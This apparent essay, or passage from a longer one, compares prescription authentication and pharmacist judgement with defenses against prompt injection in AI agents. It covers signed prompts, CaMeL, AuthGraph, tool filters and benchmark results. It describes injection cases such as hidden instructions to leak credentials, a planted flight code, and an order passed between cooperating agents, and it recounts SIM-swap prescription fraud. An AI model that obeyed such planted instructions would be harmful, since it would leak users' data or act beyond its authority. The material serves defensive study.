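Another option is to let the agent read unsigned text but check its requests when it tries to act. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that does this. A user's first request often leads an agent to write further instructions for itself or other agents, and planted text can influence those instructions. The system therefore signs every prompt, including the ones the agent writes, and attaches a set of permissions to each.

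A signed prompt contains its text, an identifying number, a link to the prompt it came from (its parent), its permissions and the signature:

P = (text, id, parent, permissions, signature).

The signature covers all the other parts, so it no longer matches if someone edits the text or swaps in looser permissions. But the key belongs to the agent, even for the first prompt. The signature shows which agent issued the prompt, and the system has to rely on an ordinary login to know which person was using that agent. This resembles the simpler way of signing a prescription, with a key that belongs to the software rather than the doctor.

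Each new prompt also carries the text and signature of its parent and of the user's original request, called the root. Software can follow these links to trace where a request came from. A second model can compare the agent's current step with the root and estimate how far the agent has strayed. Rajagopalan and Rao treat that estimate as advice because the model could be wrong.

The permissions do most of the work. They consist of a list of allowed resources A, a list of denied resources D and a set of limits C. When a prompt leads to a new one, the system combines the parent's permissions with those of the tool and the organization:

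A(new) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organization)

D(new) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organization)

C(new) = the strictest limit in any of the three.

An action is allowed only if everyone allows it and no one denies it. The new allowed list can never contain anything missing from the parent's list, because an intersection only removes items. Rajagopalan and Rao repeat this argument at each step to prove that no chain of prompts, however long, can end up with more permission than the first prompt had.

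Suppose the nurse's request permits gabapentin at the recorded dose of 300 milligrams, the renewal tool accepts up to 1,200, and the clinic's general limit is 800. The email gets the agent to write a new prompt for 800 milligrams. The limit on that prompt is

min(300, 1,200, 800) = 300 milligrams,

so the tool refuses the order. It doesn't matter how convincing the email was, because the model plays no part in the calculation.

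The system protects the agent's working history in a similar way. After each action, software calculates a new hash from the previous hash, the signature on the request and the result:

H(n + 1) = SHA-256(H(n), signature, result).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Each hash depends on the one before it, so inserting a false line into the history, such as "the user is an administrator", changes every later hash. Each request also carries a sequence number, so an attacker can't reuse an old request. But like hashed tags, the chain can't show whether an email was already false when the agent opened it.

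The history can also include signed proof that an earlier step took place. For example, a clinic could require signed proof of a doctor's approval before the tool accepts a new dose, so the agent could not just claim that the doctor had agreed.

### What the tests covered

In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) extend the system to tools and data and report a fuller set of tests. They wrote 174 test cases from 11 patterns of attack, including prompt injection, data theft and stolen access tokens, and ran them on several common frameworks for building agents. The system blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate action. It also blocked two published attacks that they recreated, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on a connector between AI agents and the code-hosting site GitHub.

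These attacks show that signatures provide little of the protection against prompt injection. In the Atlas test, a financial report contained hidden instructions to leak passwords. The agent asked to open a file of credentials, and its request carried a valid signature because the real agent had made it. The tool refused because a rule denied access to any file with "credential" in its name. Rajagopalan and Rao list prompt injection among the attacks that rules block. Signatures block other attacks, such as impersonating an agent or replacing its rules with looser ones.

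A perfect score on 174 cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. The cases mostly show that the software enforces its rules when a request breaks them, which is what its designers built it to do. They don't show whether a clinic would write the right rules, or how often an attacker could do harm without breaking any. The earlier tests of detectors were harder in one respect, because attackers could study each defense and adapt to it. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system runs on.

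Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge the system's main weakness, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". The system does not verify what an agent intends, and it cannot stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. A missing policy adds no restrictions, so if the clinic wrote a rule about doses but not about pharmacies, the agent could still send the gabapentin to a pharmacy across town.

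Someone also has to turn requests into rules. The nurse asked the agent to clear the inbox but gave no dose limit, so the clinic's software would have to look up each patient's recorded dose and set the limit before the agent opened the emails.

Signing and checking instructions takes little computing time. Rajagopalan and Rao measured about 0.1 milliseconds to create a signature and slightly less to check one, while a call to a language model typically takes at least hundreds of times as long.

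### Delegated credentials and payment mandates

When an agent uses a person's own login, the recipient can't tell which of them acted. A delegated credential solves this by naming both. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes delegation from impersonation, in which the agent's token names only the user. A delegation token names the user as its subject and the agent as the "actor", so a pharmacy could see that a program had sent a renewal on a nurse's behalf. If the agent passes the task to a second agent, the token can list both agents, but the recipient should base its decision on the user and the current actor and treat the earlier agent as information only.

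Rajagopalan and Rao add limits to the token. Their version specifies who is delegating to whom, what the recipient may do and when the permission expires. An agent can use only the permissions that it already has and that the delegator has also granted. An agent with permission to renew medicines could therefore pass on the right to renew one patient's gabapentin, but not the right to read every patient's record.

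Shopping agents need something more specific, because a bank has to know what the customer agreed to buy. In September 2025, Google and a group of payment and technology companies published the Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed instructions are called mandates. If the shopper is present, the agent fills a cart, the merchant signs it to commit to the items and the price, and the shopper signs a cart mandate for exactly that cart. If the shopper will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent may buy anything that meets those conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the shopper was present.

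The cart mandate is the closest of these to an electronic prescription, since a person reviews the exact order and signs it. An intent mandate leaves more of the choice to the agent. If a shopper authorizes up to $120 for running shoes, planted text on a product page could steer the agent to a worthless $119 pair, and the purchase would still satisfy the mandate and carry a valid signature.

### Signatures in the refill inbox

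Suppose the clinic requires a signed instruction for any change to a dose or pharmacy made through the agent. The medical director would open a form, enter the patient, the drug, the new dose, the pharmacy and an expiry date, and sign it with a token. Software outside the model would check the signature.

The email about gabapentin has no signature, so the software refuses both changes, however convincing the wording. If the director had signed a real form for 400 milligrams and someone altered it to 800, the signature would no longer match. If someone resent the original form a month later, the software would reject it as expired. The clinic still needs a rule about who may sign for what. If dose changes are up to the patient's own doctor, the software should reject one signed by the director, even if the signature is valid. These checks don't help if a criminal has taken over the director's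 credential.

Another gap appears when the agent sends its own orders, because it still reads the email. Suppose the clinic's software signs every renewal the agent sends, to prove to pharmacies that it came from the clinic. The email gives a false new dose of 800 milligrams, and the agent accepts it. The agent drafts a renewal for that dose to the pharmacy across town, the software signs it, and the pharmacy finds the signature valid. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider has tricked it into misusing authority that it really has.

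To prevent this, the clinic has to limit what its software will sign. The software could automatically sign a renewal if the drug, dose and pharmacy all match the patient's record, and pass anything else to a prescriber. The prescriber's signature should cover the pharmacy too, which the DEA's rules do not require. The clinic must also prevent the agent from changing the drug, dose or pharmacy in the record by itself, or the email could first get it to change the recorded dose to 800 milligrams.

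## The view that a genuine instruction can still be refused or limited

A valid signature on an oxycodone prescription does not show that the patient should have the drug. The doctor may be selling prescriptions or may have misjudged the dose. Pharmacists therefore refuse some prescriptions they know are genuine, and the law limits how much they may supply on each one.

Some AI developers similarly assume that planted text will sometimes fool an agent, and they restrict what the agent can do when that happens.

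### Corresponding responsibility

The federal rule on corresponding responsibility dates from 1971. eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* makes a controlled-substance prescription effective only if a practitioner issued it for a legitimate medical purpose, in the usual course of professional practice. An order that fails this test does not legally count as a prescription, even if a real doctor signed it. The doctor who wrote it and anyone who knowingly fills it face penalties.

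Pharmacists have to judge whether the drug, the dose, the patient and the doctor's other prescriptions make sense together. They can do this without repeating the diagnosis, which they usually couldn't do anyway because they have not examined the patient.

"Knowingly" also covers deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined willful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A pharmacist who suspects a doctor of selling prescriptions and therefore avoids looking up the patient's history could meet this definition, while one who overlooks a warning sign would not. But when the DEA decides whether a pharmacy may keep its registration, it also considers signs that the pharmacist should have recognized and did not resolve before handing over the drug. In 2018 a federal appeals court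 upheld the DEA's decision against Jones Total Health Care Pharmacy in Florida, which had filled orders despite signs such as long journeys and large cash payments.

In *United States v. Hayes* (1979), another federal appeals court held that when a pharmacist calls a doctor to check a prescription, the doctor's confirmation counts in the pharmacist's favor, but a jury may still conclude that the pharmacist knew the confirmation was false.

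Suppose a doctor signs an electronic order for 180 oxycodone tablets with her own token and fingerprint. Her registration is current, nobody has altered the order or used it before, and she confirms it when the pharmacist calls the number in the state's records. But the patient lives 200 miles away and is paying cash. Four other people arrived in the same car with identical orders from the same doctor, each with a second order for the sedative alprazolam. When the pharmacist asks about the diagnosis, the doctor gives the same two words for all five patients. The pharmacist should still refuse the order, even though it passes every test of authenticity, integrity, authorization and freshness.

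Recent cases against pharmacy chains concern the companies' systems as much as individual pharmacists, including whether pharmacists had the time and information to use their judgement. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Walgreens would pay up to $350 million to settle claims that it had filled millions of unlawful prescriptions between 2012 and 2023. The government alleged that the company pressed pharmacists to work too fast to check orders and stopped them from sharing information about suspicious doctors. An earlier complaint against Rite Aid, settled in 2024, alleged that the chain had deleted pharmacists' notes about such doctors. Neither settlement established that the allegations were true.

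### Refill and quantity limits

Other limits apply whether or not anyone is suspicious, and pharmacy software can enforce them by counting. With the maximum of five refills, one signature for thirty diazepam tablets can release no more than

30 × (1 + 5) = 180 tablets.

Oxycodone prescriptions can't be refilled, so a doctor may instead write several at one visit, covering up to 90 days in total. The doctor must mark each later one with the earliest date a pharmacy may fill it. Federal law sets no general maximum for the number of tablets in a single prescription, but many states limit a patient's first supply of opioids for short-term pain. Massachusetts, for example, adopted a seven-day limit in 2016.

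These limits also restrict what a criminal can get from each order placed with a stolen signing token, but the criminal can still sign another order in another patient's name.

### State prescription databases

A pharmacist can check what else a patient has received in the state's prescription drug monitoring program, a database of dispensed controlled substances such as California's CURES. If a patient received a 30-day supply on March 1 and brings in a new order from another doctor on March 12, 19 days' worth of tablets should be left. There may be a good reason for the early order, such as a higher dose, so the pharmacist should ask before refusing.

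These databases seem to work better when prescribers must check them. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) compared US states over time. Signs of misuse, such as patients getting opioids from many doctors, fell where the law required prescribers to check the database. Databases without such a requirement had no measurable effect. The effect was stronger where prescribers had to check in most cases than where they had to check only when suspicious. This is some evidence that a fixed rule works better than one that depends on a person noticing something odd.

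A database can also cast suspicion on a patient who has done nothing wrong. Maia Szalavitz's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes a woman with endometriosis whose doctors stopped treating her after software gave her a high risk score. She eventually worked out that the score probably included drugs vets had prescribed for her dogs.

### What refusals cost

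Under the figures assumed earlier for forged prescriptions, a pharmacist would suspect about 44 honest customers for each forgery caught. If the pharmacist refuses them all instead of making a phone call, the honest customers go without medicine.

The clearest evidence of harm concerns buprenorphine, a Schedule III drug that treats opioid addiction and lowers the risk of a fatal overdose. Kazerouni and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacy-related buprenorphine access barriers*, telephoned 921 pharmacies in US counties with many overdose deaths, and 20% would not dispense it. Some of the usual warning signs are misleading for this drug, because patients may travel far when no nearby doctor treats addiction and pay cash when they have no insurance. In 2019 the DEA suspended the registration of Oak Hill Hometown Pharmacy in West Virginia, partly over buprenorphine prescriptions with signs like these,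 but a federal judge lifted the suspension.

Patients who take opioids for chronic pain can have trouble even finding a doctor. Lagisetty and colleagues (2019), in *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids*, had callers pose as these patients and call 194 clinics in Michigan. About 41% of the clinics said they would not prescribe opioids to the caller. Losing the drug can be dangerous as well as painful. In *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (2021), Agnoli and colleagues followed more than 113,000 patients on stable, high doses. After a dose reduction, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 in similar periods without a reduction. The reductions may not have caused the whole difference, since doctors may cut the dose of patients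 who are already in trouble.

None of these studies measured how many of the prescriptions pharmacists refuse are legitimate. To find out, researchers would have to follow up on refused orders and review the patients' records.

### Assuming that some attacks will succeed

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the worker, so the company's software caps the refunds. Agents can face equally ordinary lies. In an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email posed as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring and told the reader's AI assistant that it had full authorization to process employee profiles. The attack worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

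To catch this email, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. OpenAI therefore also limits what a fooled agent can do. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in a conversation, software either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer.

David C makes a stronger version of the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Web developers largely solved SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a database command, because a database can keep commands and data apart. Prompt injection may never be completely fixed because a language model can't do this. David C concludes that developers should use ordinary software to limit an agent's actions, and that an organization that cannot accept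 the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for that job.

### Least privilege

The oldest such limit is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out for computer systems in 1975. Each program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. As *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out, an agent that only has to summarize an email does not need tools to send, forward or delete messages. If it lacks those tools, text planted in the email cannot make it use them.

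In the simplest version, a model reads the user's request and picks the relevant tools before the agent opens any outside text. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that this kind of tool filter cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 76 AgentDojo tasks, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In *NOMOS* (2026), which used only one group of AgentDojo tasks, a tool filter still let 11.8% of attacks through. It also lowered task completion from 79% to 58% because it removed tools the agent turned out to need. A set of fixed checks on each tool call stopped every attack and lowered completion by only 8.3 percentage points.

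David C recommends a stricter rule, under which a model that reads someone's text can do no more than that person could. A stranger can't send renewals from the clinic's account, so an agent reading a stranger's email couldn't either. But patients can't send renewals themselves, so an agent that followed this rule could read the refill inbox without being able to act on it. A refill agent has to combine outside text with a powerful tool, and least privilege alone doesn't determine how to combine them.

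### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits an agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. It could apply, for example, when a nurse asks an agent to send Dr. Lee a summary of a hospital letter.

1. A privileged model sees the nurse's request and the list of tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, gets a summary and sends it to Dr. Lee.
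2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the summary, a quarantined model reads the letter and writes one. This model has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the clinic's rules allow it to go there.

A sentence in the letter such as "forward all records to this address" may end up in the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the program already exists.

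The last check matters when a program takes an important detail from outside text. If the nurse had asked the agent to reply to whoever wrote the letter, the program would have to get the address from the letter, and a forger could supply a false one. CaMeL therefore attaches a label to each value to record its sources. In simplified form, a value v that the program computes from v₁ to vₙ has

sources(v) = sources(v₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(vₙ),

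and the interpreter allows the email only if

sources(address) ⊆ sources the clinic accepts for addresses.

If the clinic accepts addresses only from the nurse or the staff directory, the interpreter stops the reply.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) works out how much the plan and the labels each contribute. AgentDojo's banking tasks give 144 combinations of a task and an attack. In 97 of them, the plan for the user's task has no step that the attack could use, so writing the plan first is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, stopping the attack depends on the labels.

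They also found an attack that got around the plan when the labels were off. A user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file. Fixing the plan in advance therefore didn't limit which of the file's instructions the agent would follow.

The labels can fail too. Suppose a program first marks a patient "urgent", then changes this to "routine" only if an email does not mention pain. If the email mentions pain, the program skips the change, and "urgent" keeps its trusted label even though the email determined the outcome. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses this kind of influence.

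### The dual-graph defense

CaMeL keeps the planning model from seeing outside text. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, a system released in May 2026 that lets the agent read everything and then checks what it tries to do. AuthGraph builds two graphs, or maps of steps and the links between them.

A planning model that sees only the user's request and the list of tools makes the authorization graph. It lists the expected tool calls and, for each important detail, which source is allowed to supply it. Another model makes the second graph from what the agent did, including where its information seemed to come from. This model reads the planted text and may be misled by it, but can't change the authorization graph.

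In their main example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. A hotel listing contains planted text that recommends flight code EVIL-123 and a web page for "verifying" it. The authorization graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search. A checker then goes through the agent's calls in three stages:

- It blocks any unlisted tool that the agent calls after finishing the expected steps.
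- If the agent calls an unexpected tool earlier, a model judges whether the call belongs to the task. Looking at the calendar does, but opening the attacker's web page does not.
- It checks the details of each permitted call. EVIL-123 appears in the hotel results but not in the flight results, so it blocks the booking.

Attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1% with all three stages to 12% without the first, 21% without the second and 18% without the third.

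### How well they work

Wang and colleagues tested several defenses with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Defense | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
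| Tool filter | 6% | 66% | 8% | 5% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed no tasks on AgentDyn. AuthGraph lost little security or usefulness, and took about twice as long per task as an undefended agent, compared with nine times for CaMeL. One reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which the user told the agent to act on an outside text and an attacker had changed that text. They argue that the user chose to trust the text, so the agent did not exceed its authority. About 40% of the AgentDyn tasks involve some such trust, although only two of the 60 cases they sampled ended in a successful attack.

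Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Its developers first reported that it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, then 77% in a revised version, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it completed 66.7% with its rules off and 37.5% with them on.

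Their own system, Randori, completed 75% of the same tasks with GPT-5.2 and its rules turned on. Its planning model decides which outside values the program may trust before any outside text is read. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, and much of the drop depends on the model that writes the program. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 25% of tasks, compared with 59% for undefended agents. With one model, 68% of the programs would not run. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models with CaMeL's rules off and found a much smaller drop in completed tasks for the strongest, Claude Fable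 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also found that even without CaMeL, none of their 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the same model did much worse when Chen and colleagues revised their injections after each failure. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses against that kind of attacker by using a model to rewrite injections over six rounds. PIGuard, the injection detector, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of the rewritten ones through. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses overall, and it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. AuthGraph was not among the ten. Its protection may weaken more against an attacker who adapts, because two of its three stages rely at least partly on a model's judgement.

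Attackers can plant false facts instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of such attacks succeeded against CaMeL in its normal mode with GPT-5.2. None succeeded in its strict mode, which also tracks how outside data affects a program's choices.

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of some job applications. An order planted in the database passed into the summary, which the first agent included in its written request to the agent that sends messages. The second agent's planning model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. To fix this, the researchers made agents pass outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's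 planning model cannot read. The attack success rate in their main test fell from 0.2% to zero.

### Judgement and fixed limits

A pharmacist who turns away five people with identical oxycodone orders is using professional judgement, while pharmacy software that rejects a sixth refill of diazepam is applying a fixed limit. Tool filters, CaMeL and the first stage of AuthGraph also apply fixed limits, and tests of them give good evidence that such limits can stop planted text from causing particular actions.

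These tests are much less informative about an agent's judgement. Xu et al. and Ma et al. both treat the user as trusted, so an agent gets no credit for refusing a bad request from a real user. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether agents refuse requests for obvious crimes such as fraud. But a doctor who signs for the wrong dose in good faith is not asking for anything obviously criminal, and a good pharmacist would still question the order.

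The closest tested counterpart is AuthGraph's second stage, where a model checks whether an unexpected action belongs to the task. This stage contributed a great deal, but it checks only whether an action fits the request, not whether the request was wise.

Fixed limits also depend on the judgement of whoever writes them. In one defense that Xu and colleagues tested, the agent's own model wrote the list of permitted actions, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Their own system, CapLite, derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. It allows an action only if the user's request states every important detail, such as the recipient and the amount, or the user confirms the action. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28% of tasks.

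Limits could also vary with the danger, as they do in the drug schedules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three levels. Agents could look things up after a basic check, but would need the user's confirmation to change the user's own files on the basis of outside text, and approval through more than one channel to send money or email. Utah's renewal pilot has a simpler limit of this kind: it excludes all controlled substances.

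### Limits in the refill inbox

With CaMeL, the clinic's agent would write its program before opening any of the forty messages. For each message, the quarantined model would identify the patient and the medicine. The program would then look up the patient's record and, if a renewal is due, send it with the dose and pharmacy from that record. The clinic would need a rule that lets a name in an email select a record, because a stricter setting would block every renewal.

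The email in the medical director's name could then cause very little harm. At worst, it would trigger a gabapentin renewal that was already due, at 300 milligrams and from the patient's usual pharmacy, because the program never takes a dose or a pharmacy from an email.

The program would also renew a patient's tablets even if she wrote that they make her faint. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures were of this kind, where the agent can tell that another step is needed only after it has read something. The clinic should therefore have the quarantined model add any message that is more than a simple renewal request to a list for the nurse. A false message could end up on the list, but it could not cause anything to be sent.

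With AuthGraph, the agent would read the email and might try to order 800 milligrams. But the authorization graph would require the dose and pharmacy to come from the patient's record, and the checker would not find the new ones there. CapLite would be a poor fit because "clear the inbox" doesn't name a patient, a dose or a pharmacy. The nurse would have to confirm all forty renewals and might soon stop reading them.

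Now suppose the instruction is real. The patient's own doctor has signed a form for 800 milligrams three times a day, and the patient's kidneys are failing. Every check on where the instruction came from would pass. So would a general cap set at the usual adult maximum of 3,600 milligrams a day, since the new total is 2,400. But the US label for gabapentin gives a lower maximum for people with moderately reduced kidney function, 1,400 milligrams a day, and the clinic could turn that into a rule:

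daily dose ≤ maximum for the patient's latest kidney result.

The software would then hold the order for the doctor, and would do the same if the record had no recent result. A fixed limit can do part of the pharmacist's job here because someone has already turned the medical judgement into a number. A number can't be set for whether this patient's pain justifies a higher dose, or whether the patient is selling the capsules. The agent can point out relevant information in the record, but the doctor has to answer those questions. If the doctor confirms the order, the agent should send the kidney result with it, because the pharmacist can still refuse and may have no other way to see the result.

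## Whether stronger authentication stops fraud or moves it to stolen credentials

If a pharmacy accepted only electronically signed orders, stolen prescription pads and printed forgeries would pose little risk. The DEA used this argument when it first allowed electronic prescriptions for controlled substances in 2010. Health Data Management's *Rule OKs E-Scripts for Controlled Rx* quotes the agency as saying that its rules "have the potential to reduce prescription forgery".

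Critics reply that criminals who can't forge a signature will steal the credentials used to sign. The theft is then worth more, because one stolen login can send orders to pharmacies across the country. 404 Media's *How Hackers Dox Doctors to Order Mountains of Oxy and Adderall* describes criminals who break into the ordering software of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and drug wholesalers. Because the criminals use real ordering tools, a pharmacy may see nothing unusual about their requests.

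Most people on both sides accept that signatures stop some forgeries and that criminals steal credentials. They disagree about whether signing prevents more fraud than it attracts. Two recent US prosecutions show how credential theft works.

### Devin Magarian and the doctors' phones

Devin Magarian of Kissimmee, Florida, pleaded guilty on November 23, 2026 to three federal charges involving oxycodone. *Florida man pleads guilty in prescription oxycodone scheme that victimized Nassau doctors* (Mullarkey, 2026) reports that Magarian took over doctors' electronic prescribing accounts between December 2022 and March 2024 and used software to issue orders in bulk.

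According to *Florida Man Charged with Conspiracy to Distribute Oxycodone*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, many of the doctors received a flood of text messages and within days lost control of their phones, then their prescribing accounts. Prosecutors say the group had "cloned" the doctors' SIM cards, the chips that identify a subscriber to the phone network.

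A more common method is SIM swapping, in which the phone company assigns a victim's phone number to a criminal's SIM card. The criminal then receives the codes that many services send to confirm a login or reset a password. Criminals can also pay someone else to perform the swap. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) tracked three groups that advertised swaps on the messaging app Telegram, with a price for each.

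The two-factor check was probably the EPCS step that failed, though prosecutors have not published the details. A doctor would notice a missing smart card, but the phone company can move her number while she still has her phone, and she may mistake the loss of signal for a network fault. The group may also have used the phones to obtain new credentials. One of the two channels for issuing a credential can be a telephone call, according to FindLaw's *Requirements for obtaining an authentication credential*. Someone who controls a doctor's number controls that channel and may also be able to reset her email password.

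Once Magarian had an account, his software generated fake patient names, birth dates and addresses, and sent orders to pharmacies where accomplices were waiting. DEA's *FL Man Who Allegedly Commandeered E-Prescribing Privileges of Doctors Charged* describes a Telegram channel on which he announced each new round of prescriptions, which he called a "portal". Some customers bought the drugs, while others bought only the prescription and collected the drugs themselves.

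Federal prosecutors put the number of prescriptions in the thousands, while the local district attorney, Anne Donnelly, put it in the tens of thousands. According to Insurance Journal (2024), she said the group had sent 18,500 to 18 states in one five-hour period. Some of the difference may arise because one figure counts orders sent and the other counts orders filled, since accomplices could hardly have collected all 18,500. But Donnelly has also used the larger figure for filled prescriptions.

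The electronic checks accepted the orders, but a Long Island pharmacist using the older method of looking for oddities noticed a suspicious one from an out-of-state doctor and exposed the scheme. In February 2023 police arrested a man outside a Great Neck pharmacy after he collected two prescriptions that were not in his name. His contacts led them to Magarian, whom they arrested in January 2024.

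### New accounts in doctors' names

Benjamin Washington of Hyattsville, Maryland, and his accomplices gathered personal details and DEA numbers for dozens of doctors between September 2020 and May 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California (*Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison*). They obtained fake driver's licenses in the doctors' names and paid corrupt phone company employees to transfer the doctors' phone numbers to phones the group controlled. They then opened new prescribing accounts, so they did not need to break into existing ones, and sent at least 5,600 fraudulent orders for controlled substances, including oxycodone and codeine cough syrup.

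A judge sentenced Washington to 65 months in prison in January 2026. The account of the scheme is fairly reliable because Washington accepted it in his plea agreement. NADDI's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Leading Sophisticated Fraud Scheme* (2025) summarizes that agreement.

The weak step here seems to have been identity proofing, in which a company confirms a doctor's identity before issuing her credential. Prosecutors do not name the step, but an impostor would need a convincing license and a working phone number to pass it.

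Before the DEA allowed electronic orders, its *E-Authentication Risk Assessment for Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* warned of "widespread and rapid diversion" if criminals could easily steal doctors' identities. The possible harm was serious enough to call for the strictest of the government's four levels of identity assurance, but the DEA accepted the second strictest because its rules added other protections. One was separation of duties, under which an impostor with a credential would still need help from two people in the doctor's office.

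That reasoning applies to an impostor who tries to join an existing practice. But a gang that opens an account for its own practice may be able to fill both roles, using a second stolen identity if necessary. The gang would presumably also receive the doctor's monthly list of prescriptions.

One member of Washington's group asked a pharmacy technician how doctors usually send electronic prescriptions, so that the group could avoid detection. The scheme lasted more than two and a half years, and prosecutors have not said how investigators discovered it.

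### Forgers who still use paper

Criminals can steal doctors' identities in bulk without any electronic accounts. In September 2015, federal prosecutors in Connecticut charged nine people over a scheme that used forged paper prescriptions. According to DEA's *Indictment Charges 9 Individuals With Obtaining Oxycodone In Fraudulent Prescription Scheme*, the group had used the details of more than 50 doctors and other medical professionals to obtain more than 80,000 oxycodone pills since February 2013. It kept the personal details of the "runners" who took the forgeries to pharmacies so that it could print more prescriptions in their names.

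If each forgery was for 90 tablets, as in one of Magarian's sales, 80,000 pills would have taken about 890 prescriptions. Washington's group sent at least six times as many orders in a similar time. The comparison is rough because the Connecticut figure counts pills obtained, while the Maryland figure counts orders submitted, some of which pharmacies may have refused. The clearest difference is that Magarian's software could write thousands of orders in an hour, although someone still had to visit a pharmacy to collect each one.

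Paper forgery continues alongside credential theft. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Fraudulent Prescription Alert* (2026), issued on August 27, describes an organized group that targets pharmacies inside grocery stores in six cities. The group's forgeries are mostly for 60 or 80 oxycodone tablets. All are computer-generated on prescription paper, and none came by fax or electronic prescribing. A young woman who is not the patient usually presents the form, then pays with cash and a discount card. The supposed patient has no history at the pharmacy or in the state's prescription database.

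The Ohio Board of Pharmacy has also warned about every other route in the past few years. In August 2022 it reported fraudulent orders sent through EPCS and advised callbacks for codeine cough syrup. In its *Pharmacy Alert* (2024), most of the forgeries came by phone or fax. These alerts show that forgers can still use paper while pharmacies accept it, but not that signing pushed anyone back to paper, since the grocery-store group may never have tried anything else.

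The West Virginia Board of Pharmacy's *Fraudulent Scripts* includes a September 2025 warning about paper prescriptions in the name of a nurse practitioner who prescribes only electronically. Her electronic credential could not stop someone from printing a prescription in her name. Computer security specialists call this a downgrade attack, in which the attacker avoids a strong check by using a weaker method that the recipient still accepts. The board told pharmacists not to fill any paper prescription from her. A list of all electronic-only prescribers would protect others in the same way, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

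Of the board's 14 entries from July 2023 to February 2026, eight describe phone orders, four describe paper orders, one describes faxed orders and one does not specify a route. None describes an electronic order, perhaps because hijacked accounts are rare in West Virginia or because pharmacists there seldom notice them.

Regulators have good reasons to keep paper available, since software fails and doctors lose their tokens. The DEA lets a doctor with a compromised credential continue to prescribe on paper, so that a theft does not leave her patients without medicine. States can at least make the exception harder to abuse. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services (2021) warned pharmacists that when a prescriber is exempt from electronic prescribing, a written or faxed order for a controlled substance is valid only on the state's green security form.

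### Stolen tokens and a lapsed domain

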